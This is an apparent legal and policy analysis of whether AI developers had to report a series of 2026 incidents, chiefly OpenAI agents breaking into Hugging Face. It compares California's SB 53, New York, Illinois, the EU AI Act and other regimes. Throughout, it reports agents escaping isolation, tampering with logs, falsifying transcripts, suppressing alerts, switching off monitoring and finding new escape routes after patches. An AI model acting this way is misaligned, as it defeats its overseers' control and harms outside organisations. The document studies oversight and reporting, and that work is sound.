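OpenAI could still argue that it did not have to report, because the law requires that the model deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. If the only deception was minor tampering with logs, the tampering arguably demonstrated very little, however alarming the rest of the attack was. The law also does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. On the evidence public by September, OpenAI could have defended either reporting or not reporting.

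The developer has to make that decision first, and quickly. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face, its 15 days ran out on 4 August, three weeks before the company and the outside investigators published their findings. OpenAI had its own logs but had not finished reading them. Arnold and Llerena object that lawmakers have put things in the wrong order, because a report is supposed to help the authorities judge how serious an event was, but the duty to report already depends on how serious it was.

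### What California officials concluded

Cal OES gave its view before the evidence of deception came out. It was listed as a witness, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, for a California State Assembly hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, said at the hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, whose account does not include his reasoning.

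The office kept its position in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't explain why an attack by hundreds of escaped agents was not reportable. Although OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies about it, according to KQED.

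Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders have few ways to check, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES does not have to produce its anonymised summaries until 2027.

Most of the other incidents of 2026 look even less reportable than the Hugging Face incident. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or the takeover of the German wiki. The same seems true of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the visa applications and the access to Australia's Medicare portal. None of them injured anyone, and there is no public evidence that the models deceived their developers to do these things.

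The Associated Press reported a later case that is a better candidate for mandatory reporting, in which OpenAI's internal agents were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The case directly concerns the developer's monitoring, and the agents were in ordinary internal use, so the exclusion for evaluations would probably not exempt OpenAI. The duty to report would still depend on details that are not public, including whether the agents used these abilities and, if so, whether they deceived anyone. OpenAI may have reported the matter to Cal OES, but the public has no way to check.

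Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was "meaningful and impactful", though he did not consider the work finished. By September he was arguing in Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an obvious interest in this argument, but OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since also called for a stronger SB 53. In November an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

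### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena found that both states define the term exactly as California does. A single definition is easier for companies to follow than three different ones, but its gaps apply in all three states. A developer that has no duty to report an event in California therefore has little reason to think it must report the same event in New York or Illinois.

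New York is stricter in other respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The state would set up an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, and penalties could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

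The shorter deadline will matter when a developer knows that a critical safety incident has occurred. If OpenAI had decided, as Cal OES did, that the breach did not qualify, the deadline would have made no difference to Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena also criticise some states for restricting what officials may do with the assessments that companies send them about internal use of their models. They argue that a warning about a model's behaviour is much less useful if it stays in a state agency that lacks the authority or expertise to act on it.

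### The federal position

No general federal statute requires an AI developer to report an incident. Criminal law covers some of the underlying conduct. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told KQED that the Hugging Face attack would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. But that law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and OpenAI's staff never told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Act also does not require anyone to report a break-in. State data-breach laws do require notices, but from the company that lost the data rather than from a developer whose agents stole it.

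The White House has asked for more than Congress has required, but its Super Intelligence Force could not create a legal duty by declaring that notification "is not optional". It would need authority from Congress or the Constitution, or a contract that the company has signed. Companies still have some practical reason to comply, because the federal government buys AI systems and can cause trouble for companies that ignore the declaration. A developer that stayed silent would be taking a political risk, but it would not seem to be breaking any law.

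The administration's other arrangements are voluntary. In September, major developers signed a White House agreement to develop AI responsibly, which NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The White House had also reportedly finalised a framework for the government to review some models' hacking abilities before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the framework is secret and covers only closed models that pass classified benchmarks and that officials consider a national security risk. A review before release also differs from a report after an accident, and it might never have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI did not intend to release that model.

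The October guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two other agencies comes closest to filling the gap. Its definition of a "control incident" does not require harm to anyone outside the company, and the breach of Hugging Face easily fits it. But the guidance is voluntary, and the definition that companies must follow is narrower.

SB 53 could give such guidance legal force, because its substituted compliance provision lets Cal OES designate guidance documents as well as federal laws. Voluntary guidance would then bind the companies that opted into it. Other companies could keep using California's narrower definition.

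Federal law and federal contracts can also override California's SB 53. Congress could pre-empt it and replace it with a weaker duty or with none. SB 53 gives way, too, where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract required a company to keep an incident secret, for example, the company might not have to report it to California.

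Individual members of Congress have had little success getting information from OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company about the incidents it disclosed in July and asked for its logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August and referred him to its published accounts, a technical presentation and the outside research. In a follow-up letter published by his office, Casar called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs, though he thought it revealed significant security errors. Only a congressional committee, not a single member, can issue a subpoena. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 because he wanted federal rules, told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition. He blames the breach on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for success at tasks, and wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate it.

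### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken the strongest official action so far, and he did not need a reporting law to do so. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

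The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed agents to get into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the tests' value to society.

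Neither claim depends on a missed report. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. In the opening paragraphs, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of weak safeguards, poor monitoring, misleading assurances and obstructing the investigation, but does not mention a reporting deadline. The caption does not completely rule out a claim based on SB 53, because the state can treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But claiming that OpenAI should have reported the breach under SB 53 would have put the attorney general at odds with Cal OES, which had publicly concluded the opposite.

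The state accuses OpenAI of secrecy, but the complaint is mainly about how the company answered state investigators. The state says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described only some of the incidents, and only in general terms. OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy and told NPR that the suit "appears to single out" the company.

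Several of the allegations overlap with other parts of SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and a large developer that breaks its published safety framework violates SB 53. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53 bars developers from preventing or punishing protected disclosures. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law covers a wider range of misleading safety claims, including those that do not concern the deaths of 50 people or a billion dollars in damage.

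The broader law carries smaller fines. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single unreported incident under SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate one. The state also wants the court to order the company to stop the alleged misconduct and give up any profits from it. An order to stop could affect how OpenAI tests its models, but it would bind only OpenAI. Other developers would still have to report only what SB 53 covers.

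## What must developers report in the European Union and elsewhere?

Companies that sell their most capable models in Europe must also report incidents under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI told EU officials about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Act covers many harms that are too small for California's SB 53 to cover. However, the Act's definition of an incident fits AI models poorly, and the Act may not apply to a model that a company never releases.

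### The duty and the four harms

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and in some cases to national authorities. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

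Good internal governance does not take a model out of this group. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests, but the Commission's guidelines rule out using the company's safeguards to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk.

An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike California, the EU does not limit injuries to particular causes, so dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could qualify if it led to serious harm.

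The definition of a serious incident has a drafting problem, which *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces to the Act's history. The original proposal covered only AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, such as software that sorts job applications. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators added rules for the general-purpose models inside such products but reused the definition they had written for systems.

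That definition suits a product that injures its users better than it suits a model, because some of the worst things that can happen to a model hurt nobody straight away. If thieves copied a model's weights, for example, nobody would be injured and no power station would stop working. The weights are valuable property, but LawAI notes that "property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, developers would not have to report the theft in the EU, just as they would not in California.

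### The Commission's wider reading

The Commission tried to close this gap in its guidelines. In paragraph 103, it interprets serious incidents to include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Its examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of the company, by an intruder or by the model itself. The Commission reasons that such breaches are relevant to a provider's other duties under the Act, which include managing systemic risks and protecting the model from attack.

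More detailed rules are in a code of practice written by independent experts whom the Commission appointed. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set a different deadline for each type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
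| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. A company gets twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading, which makes an early warning more useful.

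After the first report, companies must send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). They must describe the chain of events, the people affected, the model's part in the incident and its root cause. This is far more than California requires. The code also requires companies to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report them. A company that followed the code would have had to pay attention to outside research like the Nightingale Collective's.

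Only the Act is binding. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce it, but a court could reject the Commission's interpretation. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. The arrangement for signatories is a mild form of substituted compliance, since following the code still means reporting incidents to the AI Office.

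### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer breaches before the public heard of them, according to Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the officials meant before OpenAI's own announcement on 21 July, OpenAI would have notified the EU within about a day of linking its agents to the attack, well within the code's five-day deadline.

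The Act's wording probably did not require a report, even though the attack was reported promptly. The attack injured nobody and caused no physical damage. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI found no public evidence of a breach of fundamental rights serious enough to require a report.

The argument for a duty therefore depends on the Commission's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. A lawyer could read it as covering only attacks on a model or on the computers that run it, whereas at Hugging Face the models were the attackers. LawAI thinks the category also covers attacks by models. One of the Commission's examples is a model that copies out its own weights, so the Commission evidently had misbehaving models in mind as well as human thieves. The code also supports LawAI's reading, because it lists cyber offences among the risks that signatories must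 manage and requires a report if a model's involvement led to a breach, even indirectly.

The self-copying example is weaker evidence than LawAI suggests, because a model that copies itself is the target as well as the attacker. But the duty to report may apply even on the narrower reading. Before the agents reached Hugging Face, they had apparently taken administrator-level control of a service in OpenAI's own research systems, which could be a breach related to the model's infrastructure.

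The breach must also be "serious", a term that neither the Commission nor the code explains clearly enough to settle this case. LawAI points to the models' behaviour, including the agents' escape from isolation, the hundreds that joined the attack and the transcripts that some of them falsified. OpenAI could reply that a serious breach is one that does serious damage, and Hugging Face's losses were modest. LawAI's approach makes more sense for a law about systemic risk, because the models' behaviour is a better guide to the next incident than the size of Hugging Face's losses.

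The main attacker was an unreleased research model, which complicates the case further, and only GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to make the incident reportable, since the Act covers indirect causes. OpenAI would then have had to describe the research model too, because a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information".

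Sol's release date complicates this argument. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, after the agents had found their new way onto the internet but before they broke into Hugging Face. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, treats Sol as a product available in Europe whose provider must report serious incidents. LawAI notes that some authors think the date matters little, because a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development.

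The Commission's reading seems more likely than not to cover the breach, but a court might not adopt it. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) still considered it unclear at the end of November whether OpenAI had to report.

### Why RubyGems apparently went unreported

OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the AI Office, according to LawAI. It may not have known at first that its agents were responsible, but that cannot explain why it still had not reported the attack after confirming in September that they were. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the law was at least part of the reason.

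OpenAI's lawyers would have had several arguments for not reporting the attack. It caused no physical damage, and the attempt to steal users' access keys apparently failed. The guidelines don't make clear whether a near miss counts. If the agents were in testing or training, OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not apply to them yet. OpenAI was under little financial pressure to take a cautious view in May, because the Commission could not impose fines until August.

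Yet OpenAI did file an incident report about the German wiki. A Commission spokesman confirmed this in September but would not say when the report arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the wiki, so OpenAI may have considered it an attempted breach. But RubyGems also fits that description, and many more people rely on it. It is hard to see how a legal test could require a report about the wiki but not about RubyGems. OpenAI may have been responding to publicity, or different staff may have made the two decisions.

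### Models that never leave the company

The Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that other lawyers take a similar view of the exemption. On this reading, a company could use a model for its own research for years without having to report anything the model did.

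There are also good arguments for a wider reading. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent loose on the internet is in the real world, although legislators were probably thinking of planned trials. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that providers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and most development happens before a model goes on sale. But a preamble only helps courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself.

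Under the Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. If a company built both a product and an unreleased research model from one run, the Commission could therefore treat them as a single model that is already on the market. The Commission also considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it in-house for work that is essential to a service it sells, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. That might cover agents that write the code for a commercial product.

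A Commission official took a position between the two readings. Punto Informatico quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This distinction is sensible if the aim is to protect Europeans without supervising every experiment, but the text of the exemption does not mention escapes. It would also make the duty depend partly on luck. If escaped agents attacked only an Australian website, the AI Office might not be told, even though their next target could be in Europe. The duty might also not cover agents that switched off their own monitoring but never left the company.

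California has almost the opposite gap, since SB 53 covers unreleased models but, for most types of incident, requires a report only if someone is injured. Neither law clearly covers an unreleased model that breaks into a company's systems without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer.

### What the Commission can do about a missing or incomplete report

The Commission has had much stronger powers than Cal OES since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The fines of up to 7% mentioned in some news reports are for banned uses of AI.

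The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited by Constantin, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered about the summer's breaches insufficient. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. By mid-October the Commission had not announced that either company had broken the law.

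These follow-up powers make the quality of the first report less important than it is in California. But the AI Office needs enough people to read what it receives. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. GovAI points out that EU law does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or developers to share what they learned with one another. The law does let the Commission share information with American regulators, LawAI notes, so a report filed in Brussels could reach US officials who had no right to demand it.

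The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that nobody knows yet whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, it is weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission could still investigate and fine the company for the failures described in the report.

### Australia, the United Kingdom and China

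Elsewhere, the most important reporting duties come from general laws on cybersecurity and personal data. Like American data-breach laws, these laws usually require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it.

In Australia, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents to the government, in the worst cases within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. Organisations that hold personal data must also report breaches that are likely to cause serious harm. When OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal, any duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which did not know about the breach. OpenAI knew, but these laws do not seem to have required it to tell anyone. The data-breach rules might not have applied at all, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened personal records.

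Australia's general cyber rules already include something close to a safe harbour for ordinary cyberattacks, an idea that is relevant to AI. Guidance from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) has a section on "limited use", meaning restrictions on what officials may do with the information that companies give them about an incident.

The United Kingdom similarly requires organisations to tell the data protection regulator about most personal data breaches within 72 hours, but its code of practice on AI cybersecurity is voluntary. When the government set out that code in early 2025, it also promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, but it had not enacted any by September 2026.

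China's Cybersecurity Law also places its general reporting duty on network operators, who must report security incidents on their own networks. A law of this type might still cover a runaway agent if it broke into its developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. The developer would then report as a victim, and might not have to mention the other organisations its agents had attacked.

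## How does internal governance excuse developers from reporting, and what is the case for it?

Good internal governance does not excuse a developer from reporting under California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and also report their critical safety incidents. Safeguards do not exempt a highly capable model under the European Commission's guidelines either. Some developers may have asked for exemptions, but two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI audits. The Illinois law requires incident reports from companies that must also maintain a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

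Internal governance still affects what the authorities learn. Parts of SB 53 depend on the developer's own decisions. California legislators also considered shielding privately certified developers from lawsuits, and in September 2026 the White House settled for voluntary internal controls. None of these is an express exemption from reporting, but some have a similar effect.

### Where SB 53 relies on the developer's judgement

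The legislature defined a critical safety incident, so a company cannot substitute its own definition. But the company is the first to apply that definition, and its framework must describe how it identifies such incidents. One developer might send every suspicious transcript to its lawyers, while another might send only those in which somebody got hurt, and both could be following their published frameworks. The attorney general could later dispute a decision not to report, but only after learning about the event from somebody else.

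SB 53 sensibly excludes deception from reporting when it occurs in a test designed to bring it out. Developers deliberately give models opportunities to deceive them, to find out before release whether the models will do it. If every deception in these tests counted as an incident, the company that tested hardest would file the most reports, and it might decide to test less.

However, the developer also decides what each evaluation is for, and SB 53 does not require it to record the purpose in advance. After an embarrassing result, the developer could describe a general safety test as a test for deception. A dated test plan would show the original purpose, but SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to demand one.

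Even an honest use of the exclusion can keep important evidence out of incident reports. Suppose a model defeats its developer's best monitoring for the first time, in a test meant to find out whether it could. The state would want to know, but the developer would not have to file an incident report. The state might still find out through risk assessments, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model and must send Cal OES summaries of any that concern internal use.

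Those internal-use summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. They cover only the assessments the developer has made, and SB 53 sets no minimum number of assessments or standard of thoroughness. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, companies have an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all.

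The framework limits this problem a little. It must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework, so one that promised monthly assessments could not quietly stop making them. But it could promise fewer from the start, or change the framework and publish a justification within 30 days.

SB 53's substituted compliance provision, which lets developers opt into a designated federal standard, comes closest to an exemption from reporting to California. Cal OES can designate only federal documents that are meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and must withdraw a designation if the document stops meeting the state's conditions. Developers that opt in can later opt out.

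California might receive no reports from the companies that opted in, but only because they were meeting a public federal standard. The quality of their own governance would not exempt them. The provision therefore offers little support for letting a private framework replace a report.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Although SB 813 concerned lawsuits rather than incident reports, it shows California legislators considering how much legal protection to give a company in return for approved private oversight. They began by proposing a lot of protection, but very little remained by the end.

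Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured somebody or damaged property, the developer would have had an affirmative defence. It could have defeated the claim by proving that the product was certified at the time, even if the victim showed that the developer had been careless. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct.

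The bill would also have required each private MRO to plan how developers would disclose incidents and newly detected risks to it. The MRO would have reported to the legislature and the attorney general once a year. SB 53 was not yet law, so an MRO might have known about incidents that no California official had heard of.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) set out the case against the shield, which is that immunity from liability weakens people's reason to be careful and removes compensation for those they injure. The committee's staff also doubted that the certifiers, called MROs, would be independent. The bill required the attorney general to consider an MRO's independence from the industry but set no threshold for it, and each MRO would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become an MRO.

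The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about liability law, both opposed Senate Bill 813. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also urged caution about setting expectations too early over who certifies that companies are acting in good faith.

By May 2025 the affirmative defence had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption too.

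The text that became law in September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), leaves audits voluntary. A state agency has until 2028 to set up a process for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". A developer may pay its auditor at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from the developer's AI, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

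Under SB 813, a developer can now use an audit only as evidence, and a jury can still find that the developer was careless. Many courts would probably have considered the audit anyway. SB 813 also leaves the duty to report under SB 53 unchanged, so even an excellent audit doesn't excuse a developer from reporting.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories promised four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside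 auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will oversee everyone involved.

If companies keep these promises, the accord could prevent incidents. It covers training, where several of the 2026 incidents began, and it gives directors a reason to ask whether monitoring works. It also goes beyond what SB 53 requires. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and have the results sent to the attorney general, but the enacted version requires only that a framework describe how the company uses third parties.

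None of the four commitments involves telling a victim or a government about an incident. The board committee will "receive reports", but these come from the company's own teams and its auditors. Illinois's law, by contrast, gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the audit reports and requires companies to publish summaries.

The companies also have a lot of freedom in how they carry out the accord. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor and specifies no testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

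Trump presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. But the signatories accepted in the text that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Although the administration favoured self-policing, the White House demanded in October that companies notify the authorities of incidents.

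### What developers and trade bodies have asked for

OpenAI publicly supported mandatory rules in 2026, although it did not always say what they should contain. In June its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should "continue to be developed through democratic institutions". In September the company called for mandatory national rules. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, backed mandatory disclosure at the Australian inquiry.

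Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, while it was still a bill, and has since asked for much stricter regulation. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test them and the authorities to be able to block or reverse a release that fell short of high safety standards. A framework Anthropic published with the essay would give independent evaluators the company's unredacted risk reports and let them publish their criticisms.

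These positions may partly reflect self-interest. One national standard costs less to follow than several state ones, and large developers can afford compliance more easily than small competitors. An authority also would not learn from pre-release testing about an agent that escaped during training. But a company that asks for binding rules and outside evaluators is not claiming that its internal governance is enough.

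The trade associations have been more hostile to regulation, mostly over who would oversee companies. TechNet opposed SB 813 because companies could face a "growing patchwork" of state standards that might conflict. This is a fair complaint about audit standards, but it applies less to incident reports because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, although their deadlines differ. It also supports having a single reporting duty rather than none.

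In a letter about a related bill, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations argued that AI auditors should be independent, certified professionals who are accountable for their mistakes. They called today's AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". If they are right, the outside audits promised in the White House accord will be a weak check for some years, so they are a poor reason to give up incident reports.

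### The competence argument

Finding out why an AI agent misbehaved requires the logs, the instructions it received and some knowledge of how the company trained it. The developer has all three, while Cal OES would have to get them from the developer and might not understand them. A hasty report could also be wrong, and officials who misread it might demand the wrong fix or distract engineers still trying to contain the problem. On this view, the people who understand the incident should decide what it means before anyone else hears about it.

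OpenAI acted on a version of this reasoning when it delayed telling Australia about the Medicare portal. Kwon presented the delay as a mistake, so he is not defending the argument, but the instinct behind it is common and often reasonable.

The California Chamber of Commerce made a related point about SB 813, which at that stage would have created a seven-member commission to set AI standards. It doubted that any seven people could have enough expertise to cover medicine, finance, infrastructure and the other fields that use AI. But the Chamber was discussing standards rather than incident reports, and its preference for established bodies that consult thousands of experts does not support letting a company judge its own incidents.

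Incidents are difficult to interpret, so that part of the argument is correct. Even the METR and Redwood researchers, who had access to OpenAI's transcripts, could not read them all themselves. An emergency office that received only a paragraph about an incident would have more trouble interpreting it.

But insiders get things wrong too, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they advised that the test could continue. Outsiders such as the Philadelphia police and Hugging Face also had information that the developers lacked. A first report can be short, and the company can correct it later. The competence argument is a good reason to hire experts to read the reports and to tolerate early mistakes in them, but it does not justify keeping the incident secret.

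### The candour argument

Suppose an engineer writes in an internal review, "I saw the alert and assumed it was a false alarm." Her colleagues might then rewrite the alert, change the staffing or add a second check. If she expects a prosecutor to read the review, she may write that the team "processed the alert in line with procedure", or may prefer to discuss it over the phone. A reporting duty could therefore give the authorities more documents while everyone, including the company, learns less about what went wrong.

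This argument requires three claims to be true: that safety depends on what people admit voluntarily, that outside reporting makes them admit less, and that this loss outweighs what outsiders learn. The survey of physicians that Wei and Heim cite offers some support for the second claim. Hoefer comes close to applying this argument to AI when he warns that plaintiffs can use candid reports, but he has not concluded that companies should be exempt.

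California cited one of OpenAI's disclosures in the lawsuit, which will not reassure other companies. A lawyer at another developer might well advise disclosing less. Arnold and Llerena argue that voluntary reporting exposes the most forthcoming companies to more scrutiny than the least cooperative ones, and they see this as a reason to require every company to report.

An exemption from reporting would do little to protect the engineer. The attorney general can subpoena documents without any reporting law, and did so in OpenAI's case. A developer can report that agents escaped on a certain date and reached a certain company without revealing who ignored which alert. If fear of outsiders is the problem, it would make more sense to protect the internal review, or to limit how the authorities can use a report, than to abolish the report.

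### The sufficiency argument

A supporter of the sufficiency argument would say that a developer can fix a fault faster than any regulator. It can stop a training run, change a test or withdraw a model within hours. It also has strong reasons to act, because another incident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. If the aim of reporting is to fix the fault, and the company has independent auditors and directors who check the repair, a report to the government might only add paperwork.

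When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signed the White House accord, he said that the controls and audits "should give people more confidence" that each lab's technology will work as intended. He did not claim that they make incident reports unnecessary. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of new AI regulation, makes a broader case for flexible voluntary standards, backed by courts and existing laws that deal with harm after it happens. But courts can deal only with harms that somebody has discovered, so his approach also needs a way for victims to find out about them.

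The argument would be strongest for a fault that affected nobody outside the company, that the company fixed completely, and that other companies were unlikely to share. Reporting such a fault to an outside body might add little. But only the company can judge whether a fault meets these conditions, and it may be mistaken. In early July, OpenAI blocked the escape routes it knew about and restarted its tests, and its agents found another way out the next day.

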